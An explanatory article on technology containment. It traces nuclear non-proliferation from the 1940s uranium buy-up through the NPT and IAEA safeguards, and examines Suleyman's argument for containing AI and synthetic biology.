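# Containment of Dangerous Technologies and Its Nuclear Model

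## What containment of a technology means

Containing a technology means limiting its spread and the harm it does, and keeping the power to stop particular uses, while research and ordinary use continue. It is one way for a society to handle something too useful to give up and too dangerous to leave to everyone. Uranium is the old example, since it can fuel a power station or a bomb that destroys a city. A newer one is the benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints strands of DNA to order. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), put its price at a few tens of thousands of dollars and describe a seminar at which a professor warned that someone working at home could soon use such tools to make pathogens deadlier than any in nature.

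Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, gave the best-known account of containment in that book. He defines it as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down" technologies, and applies it to AI and to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones.

Containment is a fairly new policy aim. Attempts to forbid weapons are much older, but nearly all of them concerned use in war. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in fighting by and against Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and bullets that expand in the body. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) dates the wish to control a technology's spread in peacetime to 1945 and the atomic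 bomb. It acknowledges a few forerunners. The Washington Naval Treaty briefly limited the size of warships, and between the wars Winston Churchill and others wanted to put air power under international control. But the long record begins with the bomb, which is why people debating how to contain AI so often end up arguing about nuclear history.

The three main alternatives to containment are censorship, a halt, and resilience. A government uses censorship to keep outsiders from learning how to make the dangerous technology. Supporters of a halt want the work to stop, at least for a time, and accept the loss of its benefits. Supporters of resilience expect the capability to spread whatever anyone does, so they focus on preparing for the harm and recovering from it.

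### Four uses of the word

The word "containment" causes some confusion because other fields use it differently. Biologists contain a microbe by keeping it inside a laboratory with sealed rooms and strict procedures. Computer scientists contain an AI system by running it on a computer with no connection to the outside world. Both uses refer to keeping one thing in one place, whereas containment of a technology concerns who has the ability at all, wherever they are. A laboratory may contain its own virus perfectly while fifty others grow the same strain carelessly. A licensing system that restricts the work to five excellent laboratories also does little good if one of them leaks.

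Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, keeps these meanings apart. His programme is not to put AI into "a sealed box", though he thinks rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen would need one. He also separates his programme from the most famous use of the word, the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, but this separation is less clear because he borrows the name from that policy and opens his essay with it.

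### Kennan's policy

On 22 February 1946, George Kennan, chargé d'affaires at the US embassy in Moscow, sent Washington the Long Telegram, a cable of some 5,000 words on why the Soviet Union behaved as it did. He wrote that the Soviet Union responded to force rather than reason, and that it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. American officials had assumed that economic and diplomatic incentives could improve its conduct. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* recounts, the word "containment" came the next year, in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. Kennan signed it "X" because he still worked for the State Department.

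*The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947) called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The United States would meet Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever the pressure appeared. Kennan expected this to outlast the Soviet Union rather than defeat it. The Soviet people were exhausted, the economy had plenty of heavy industry but hardly any proper roads, and nobody knew how power would pass to a successor after Stalin. If the West could contain the Soviet Union for ten or fifteen years, he thought, frustration would push the regime towards "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

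Kennan also thought that much depended on whether the United States managed its own affairs well. He disliked how his successors made containment more military, a change that David Krugler's introduction to Kennan's *The Long Telegram* (1946) traces to NSC 68, a 1950 government strategy paper.

Very little of this carries over to a technology. Kennan's adversary was a government, which could tire, change its leaders or decide that some country was not worth the trouble, so pressure could work on it in a way that it cannot work on the falling price of a DNA synthesiser. Kennan also believed that time favoured the side doing the containing, whereas Suleyman claims that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use until it is everywhere. Waiting patiently does not contain a technology that spreads this way. One of his examples is the car. Eight years after building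 the first practical one, Carl Benz had sold 69. A little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines.

Suleyman does borrow the breadth of Kennan's approach. He wants to combine law, treaties, engineering, company culture and public opinion to address the problem. That is reasonable, but it gives no guidance on how to keep particular actors from getting a particular capability.

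### The nuclear model was a different policy

Advocates of containment look for that guidance in the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its early history suggests that it was distinct from Kennan's policy, though both date from the same years. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which Baruch drew, depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Less than four months before Baruch presented his plan, Kennan had warned Washington that the Soviet leaders believed no permanent accommodation with the United States was possible. The aim behind Baruch's plan survived after the plan itself failed.

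Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons. It is horizontal when more states acquire the bomb and vertical when states that already have it enlarge or improve their arsenals. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), policymakers treated these as a single problem in the 1940s and 1950s, and arms control between the superpowers became separate only from the 1960s. Non-proliferation now usually means policy against the horizontal kind. Writers on AI and biotechnology also use "non-proliferation" in this sense, but extend it from states to groups and individuals.

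In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues that the United States worked for seven decades to slow, stop or undo the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences where it failed. He calls this "inhibition" and counts it as a third great aim of American strategy after 1945, alongside the two that histories tend to describe, containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets and liberal politics. The tools of inhibition included treaties, sanctions, export controls, promises of military protection and threats of force, which historians had rarely seen as parts of one policy.

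The best evidence that containing nuclear weapons was a separate aim from containing Moscow is that Washington put pressure on its own allies. In *To Stem the Tide* (2015), a shorter essay, Gavin points out that Washington threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with pariah status or worse if they built the bomb, and offered them protection if they did not. It even encouraged Britain, its closest ally, to give up its nuclear weapons or place them under American control. These policies make little sense as a way of containing Moscow, since all four countries were helping the United States do that.

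The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was a partner of the United States in containing nuclear weapons. The two superpowers created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They shared intelligence on states that were trying to build a bomb. The United States even asked the Soviet Union to join it in military strikes on China's nuclear programme. Gavin adds in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) that a history that merges the nuclear story with the Cold War cannot fully explain why two enemies cooperated to keep the bomb from their own allies.

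Gavin presents this as self-interest, not altruism. Nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a strong one, so the strongest state had the most freedom of action to lose. He quotes an official of the George W. Bush administration whose "ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one".

Other historians think that he overstates how independent the policy was. Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), points to the late 1950s, when Washington chose to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies instead of joining Moscow to stop their spread. In 1960 a congressional committee inspecting bases in Europe found that American control over some of the shared weapons was dangerously weak. Nuti thinks non-proliferation became a higher priority in the 1960s because the military balance changed. Once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, a war that an ally might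 start became too dangerous. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, cites the case of Pakistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being".

Julia Macdonald doubts Gavin's method because he counts so many policies as inhibition, from help with civilian nuclear power to the stationing of American warheads in allied countries, that it is hard to say what would not count. This weakens the larger claim that inhibition was a grand strategy in its own right. The smaller claim, that the United States systematically tried to keep the bomb from other countries, holds up well. Even Nuti calls it sound, though he disputes how often that aim took priority.

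A government that denies a technology to one rival but shares it freely with its friends is following Kennan's idea of containment. To follow the non-proliferation precedent, it would also have to press its friends to go without the technology, give them something in return, and bargain with the rival.

### What made the bomb controllable

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although according to Gavin dozens now know enough to build one. Politics explains much of this gap, and physics explains some of it.

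Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between three and five per cent, while weapons designers want about ninety per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and making reactor fuel takes more than half of the separating work that a weapon requires.

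Another route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but builds up inside a reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A chemical treatment called reprocessing then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. A state with neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant has no practical way to make its own fissile material, however good its physicists are.

These plants are therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input or supplier that anyone seeking the capability must rely on. They are also dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful ends, so inspectors cannot simply forbid the equipment and have to track how its owners use it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many early proposals for international control opened with the dual nature of nuclear energy.

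### Compute, weights and open models

AI is dual-use too, but it is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses throughout the economy. Enriched uranium has so few legitimate buyers that an inspectorate can identify them all. A capable AI model is useful to almost any office, school or hospital, so each restriction on it burdens far more people.

Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, comes up constantly in the debate over containing AI. It is supplied by physical chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. According to Suleyman, the compute used to train large models grew a billionfold in about a decade. More compute is only part of the reason for AI's progress, though. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* also lists better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets.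 Neither of those requires a building that an inspector could visit. One of the main disputes about containing AI is whether compute can be a chokepoint in the way that enrichment plants are.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. The largest models now have trillions of them. Weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, provided they have enough compute to run it, which is less than training requires. Nothing in the nuclear case is quite like this. Stolen plutonium is missing from the place it came from, and thieves cannot make more of it by copying it. Trager makes a related distinction about autonomous weapons, whose software spreads easily through copying, while the hardware for large swarms may take the resources of a large organisation.

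Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and give customers remote access, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Users can then study the model, adapt it and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found misuse of such models harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* estimates that open-weight models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones.

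## How nuclear technology was controlled after 1945

### Buying up the ore

The first method of control was to buy up the raw materials, starting a year before there was a bomb. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium and thorium ore and the rights to mine more. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, also ran the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. He wanted ore for that programme and as little as possible for anyone else, above all the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff went through tens of thousands of documents on deposits in more than fifty countries. The Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to keep Congress from asking questions.

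The American and British governments most wanted uranium from the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944) set out the terms. Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide and give the two governments first refusal on the Congo's other uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract ended. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but needed their consent to use it for energy. In return, it would receive a share in any commercial power they developed from the ore.

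This appeared to work very well. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told his superiors that by December 1945 the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of current uranium output. He added that complete control was impossible. Looking ten years ahead and ignoring cost, he estimated that the Trust's countries held only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits, and that Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves was not very worried. At a meeting whose minutes the State Department later published, he said that he hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years, and that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

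The Soviet Union mined uranium regardless of cost, first in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and then also in remote parts of its own territory. By 1948 it had enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment, and in August 1949 it tested a bomb. Market share was the wrong measure for the Trust to use. By Groves's own estimate, an atomic project needed a working stock of only about 100 tons, and a government that could find that much had little reason to care who owned the other 97 per cent of the market.

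U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) wrote the monopoly into domestic law. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country, with compensation for existing holders. Nobody else could own a plant for making the material, except research equipment too slow to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Uranium in the ground needed no licence, but anyone selling or exporting it after mining needed one, except for trivial amounts. The Commission could lend fissile material to laboratories and hospitals, but never enough to one applicant for a weapon. Congress ordered it to lend enough for "widespread independent research".

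The Act also restricted the sharing of information, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan* that the Act made it illegal for Washington to honour its wartime agreements as the British understood them. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Government ownership in the United States was temporary. Congress substantially rewrote the law in 1954, and in 1964 it allowed private ownership of fissile material while keeping the power to regulate it. The U.S. Code (2010) now exempts licensed plants from the old rule of government ownership.

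### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected inspection alone

Many officials in Washington knew that the American nuclear monopoly would not last. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson began to study international control, and it passed the technical work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was the best known of them, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) came out in March and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It began with the idea that most people had at the time, which was that every country would renounce the bomb and run its own atomic industry under international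 inspection.

They decided unanimously that this could not work. Because enrichment plants are dual-use, an inspector at a nationally run plant would mainly see legal activity and have to guess how the government meant to use the product. Other governments would have to guess too, and any that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

Inspection also posed discouraging practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard one diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted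 of policing and auditing. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they inspected, and would eventually have to look for factories that worked on principles unknown to them.

The consultants proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run everything dangerous, and that countries and companies be allowed to do the rest. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. Those problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that into a weapon.

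| Dangerous: for the Authority | Safe: open to countries and companies |
| --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

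Banning national enrichment plants would make inspection much easier, because any plant an inspector found under a country's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority's own scientists would run such plants and do research, so they would have a good idea of what a hidden one looked like. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in what Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a strategic balance, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain a large advantage.

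All of this depended on uranium, which the consultants wrote was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Protection would be vastly more difficult, they wrote, if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They were right about uranium but too confident that fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun, would be impossible on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952. Luckily for efforts to control nuclear weapons, a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so it still requires fissile material.

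Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The consultants believed that an additive could make uranium-235 and plutonium useless for bombs but still good for reactors, and that a government that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible, which is fair for plutonium but too strong for uranium. Mixing uranium-235 with plenty of uranium-238 makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, and ordinary reactor fuel today is such a mixture. Even on the consultants' assumptions, safe reactors would have supplied only about half of the world's atomic power, because the dangerous reactors that made their fuel would have generated about as much.

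### What Baruch changed, and why the plan died

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise, according to Wu. One of Baruch's aides thought scientists were too inflexible for diplomacy.

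Baruch kept the Authority but reduced what it would own, leaving mining and refining to private companies. He added penalties for countries that broke the rules, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The Spectator (1946) quoted him: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He also wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's, before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted to know and then withdraw with little loss.

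In the text that Evatt sent to the Australian government (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*), the United States would give up the bomb only after a control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch was not solely responsible for this order, since Acheson's committee had already stressed that its version did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any particular date.

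Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so each government was in effect asking the other to go first.

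A scientific committee of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission reported in the autumn of 1946 that it saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. On 31 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals, but the vote meant very little without Soviet support. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to offer in exchange for an agreement.

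Wu thinks that the Americans relied too much on a technically sound plan and thought too little about what the Soviet Union would need from it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They argue that by mid-1946 Washington had lost whatever hope it had and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this account. Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The long argument about the veto probably mattered less than the order of the steps, because the only serious sanction against a great power with atomic bombs was war.

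### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

The next method was close to the one Barnard and colleagues had rejected. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States wanted to share the peaceful uses of the atom. Under the programme that became known as Atoms for Peace, countries could have research reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to use them for weapons and accepted checks. Eisenhower also wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it to others.

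The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, writes that it was originally meant to be a supranational organisation that could hold nuclear materials itself. That role stayed very small because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The IAEA instead came to provide technical help and carry out inspections. At first its inspectors checked only the reactors and materials covered by an agreement, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another nearby that was never inspected.

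Countries owned the plants and inspectors visited them, the arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless. But now a country without an atomic industry could have one years earlier in return for accepting inspectors. As a result, many more countries acquired trained physicists, reactors and used fuel containing plutonium. Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace probably sped up proliferation, but also produced many of the institutions that later worked against it.

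### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, replaced the patchwork of individual deals with general obligations. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition, and a state that first exploded a device after the cutoff cannot qualify.

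Under Article I, those five states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state that has none make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including what they produce themselves. This was the big change from Atoms for Peace, under which inspectors had tracked imported items. The article also forbids every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, from exporting nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material involved.

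States that forgo nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive commitments in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to help one another do so. In Article VI all members, which in practice means the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and many states without weapons complain that they have kept their side of an unequal bargain.

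The treaty lets a member build an enrichment plant, which the consultants of 1946 had listed as a dangerous activity, as long as the member declares the plant and lets inspectors in. Under Article X, a member may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Together these provisions leave a large gap, because a government could legally do much of the difficult work of making a bomb and then withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though it had broken the rules well before it left. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

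The NPT plausibly succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed for two reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, close to Nuti's, that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. The treaty also required far less of them than the plan had, since neither had to give up any bombs or open its weapons plants to foreigners.

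### India's test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described the explosion as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in exchange for India's promise to use them peacefully. India had not joined the NPT, and no international inspectors were checking the reactor. Such a promise offered little protection if a government could describe a bomb as a peaceful explosion.

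The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The buyer must also promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, including a supposedly peaceful one, guard them against theft, and pass on the same conditions if it resells them. The suppliers agreed to be especially careful about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 they added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, and agreed that most buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before buying anything on the trigger list.

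The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members write the rules together, and each government applies them through its own export laws. This works as long as nobody outside the group can make the equipment, and it weakens as more countries learn how.

### How safeguards work

Under the standard NPT safeguards agreement, inspectors are supposed to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for others to react. The risk of early detection is also meant to deter governments from trying. Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own plutonium, and the agreement does not require them to.

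The process starts when the state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors then visit to check whether the plant matches the design. They need the design to know where material can be stored, where it can be measured, and how it could leave.

Operators then account for the material. They divide a plant into zones, record everything that enters, leaves or stays in each one, and from time to time stop to measure the whole stock. This is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers, which an inspector can count. It is much harder at plants that handle powders, liquids or gases. A tank of plutonium solution, for example, contains nothing to count, so the operator has to measure the volume and analyse a sample to find how much plutonium the tank holds.

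Between visits, inspectors rely heavily on seals and cameras. After checking a container, an inspector closes it with a numbered seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving signs. Cameras record activity around storage ponds, doors and cranes. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors can accept the previous measurement without repeating it.

Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check the seals, count items and measure a random selection of them. They send some samples to laboratories. If the numbers do not agree, the IAEA asks for an explanation. Most discrepancies turn out to result from mistakes in measurement or paperwork.

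If the explanation is not good enough, the Director General reports to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can report a breach to the Security Council. The IAEA can cut off its own assistance, but the Council decides on sanctions or force, and its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

How much material counts, and how quickly should the alarm go off? The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these goals:

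| Material | Significant quantity | Time in which to detect a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium separated from used fuel | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a first bomb, allowing for some waste. It is not a minimum. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

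The deadlines reflect how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. Used fuel is intensely radioactive and needs reprocessing first, which gives inspectors more time. The goal for separated plutonium looks rather long, because the same glossary estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. A state that had prepared everything else in advance could have the parts ready before a monthly check found anything missing.

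### An example of accounting error

A reprocessing plant with the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, would handle about 7,200 kg of plutonium a year if plutonium made up 0.9 per cent of the fuel.

At the end of the year, accountants calculate the "material unaccounted for" by adding what came in to the opening stock, then subtracting what went out and the closing stock. With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero. If the measurements have an error of 1 per cent, the standard the IAEA's glossary gives for plutonium at reprocessing plants, the standard error of the result is 1 per cent of 7,200 kg, or 72 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the result will differ from zero by more than 72 kg in about one year out of three.

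The inspectors therefore need a threshold. If they will accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, they have to set it 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 118 kg. If they also want a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss, that loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. Together that makes about 3.3 standard errors:

3.3 × 72 kg ≈ 238 kg

This is about 30 significant quantities. Stealing 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. To catch that theft reliably with annual accounts, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03 per cent.

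More frequent accounts help, but only partly. If the plant closes its books every month, it handles 600 kg at a time. Considering only the error on that flow, the standard error is 6 kg and the detectable loss is about 20 kg. That is still two and a half significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. The errors also don't reliably cancel out over the year, since an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read slightly high in June.

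This problem occurs at operating plants. In 2003 Japan reported that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a cumulative shortfall of about 206 kg of plutonium, built up over about 25 years. It later revised the figure to 59 kg, which is still seven significant quantities.

Inspectors also need cameras and seals to compensate for measurement error, because these do not depend on weighing anything. To steal 8 kg of plutonium, someone has to open a vessel, connect a pipe or carry a container through a door, and a camera can record that however much the plant holds. At large reprocessing plants, inspectors also have their own instruments on the tanks and are present whenever the plant is running. But a camera cannot show how much is missing. If it fails, or the government switches it off, the inspectors have to measure everything again, with the same 1 per cent error.

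### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting for declared material, however good, does not reveal a plant that a state has kept secret. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. One of Iraq's methods was to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used this method, but the United States had then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to be using it.

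The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that a state can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory, where microscopic particles can reveal undeclared enrichment or reprocessing.

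Even with these powers, inspectors cannot go wherever and whenever they like, and the protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force. A government that plans to cheat has a reason not to join, although other governments can at least treat its refusal as a warning.

### Civil reactors and research continued

None of these methods stopped civilian nuclear work. More than 400 power reactors now operate in about thirty countries. Weapon design stayed secret, but physicists kept studying the nucleus and publishing their findings. In 1954 twelve European governments founded CERN, a laboratory for nuclear and particle physics that does no military work. Doctors now use radioactive tracers, which the consultants of 1946 considered the clearest case of a safe activity, in tens of millions of procedures a year.

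## Suleyman's case for layered containment

Suleyman wants a similar outcome for AI and synthetic biology, in which research and ordinary use continue but societies can still stop the worst applications. He is less confident than many admirers of the nuclear precedent that anyone can achieve it. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", and they admit that nobody yet has a plan.

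### Why he expects the technology to spread

Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Johannes Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman treats this as typical. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, so they spread. Companies want the profits, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and researchers want to publish, so a technology can end up everywhere without anyone planning it.

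P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a summary of the book, lists attempts by rulers and trades to stop the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. It also lists the broader resistance to foreign technology under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and China's Qianlong emperor, but none of these efforts worked in the long run.

These examples don't prove as much as Suleyman needs. The Tokugawa shoguns kept out most foreign trade and technology for more than two centuries, and even two decades would be a success for anyone trying to contain AI. Most of the bans also applied in only one country or trade, while competitors elsewhere kept using the technology. That supports seeking international agreement at least as much as it supports the view that bans are hopeless.

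Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, though Suleyman calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule. Thousands of warheads are still deployed, new states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. In 2017, nuclear material disappeared from a US government employee's car. But an accident with an American warhead is weak evidence about whether other countries can get one.

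Suleyman counts the accidents because he wants to contain both the spread of a technology and the harm it does, which are different goals. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he offers aircraft as an example of successful containment. Regulators made aircraft safe, but every country still uses them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but each of them could still kill millions of people. Containing AI the way aircraft were contained would take engineering standards and inspectors, while containing it the way nuclear weapons were would mean keeping it from most of the world. Suleyman wants some of each, and it is often unclear which he has in mind.

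### Four features

Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features that make AI and synthetic biology unusually hard to contain. The first is asymmetry: a few people can do enormous damage. The professor who worried about DNA synthesisers told the seminar that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The second is hyper-evolution, in which the technology improves so quickly that rules are out of date by the time they take effect. The third is omni-use, a stronger version of dual-use in which the same AI model can help with almost anything. The fourth is autonomy, the growing ability of these systems to act without a person directing each step.

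Nuclear weapons share only asymmetry, and only partly. They let a weak state deter a strong one, but small groups still cannot acquire them. They have one purpose, their basic design has changed slowly, and they do nothing until someone uses them.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also give tests of how containable a technology is, which include whether it has one use or many, whether it is physical or software, and whether its price is falling. Nuclear weapons do well on all of these and AI does badly. The main exception is the hardware that AI runs on, which is physical, expensive and made by very few companies.

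### The narrow path

If these technologies spread freely, Suleyman expects someone will eventually use them to cause an engineered pandemic or a devastating cyberattack. Frightened governments might watch everyone all the time, which he thinks would also be a disaster. He calls this choice between catastrophe and dystopia "the dilemma". The "narrow path" is whatever balance of openness and closure avoids both, and he expects it to become harder to find as the technology gets cheaper.

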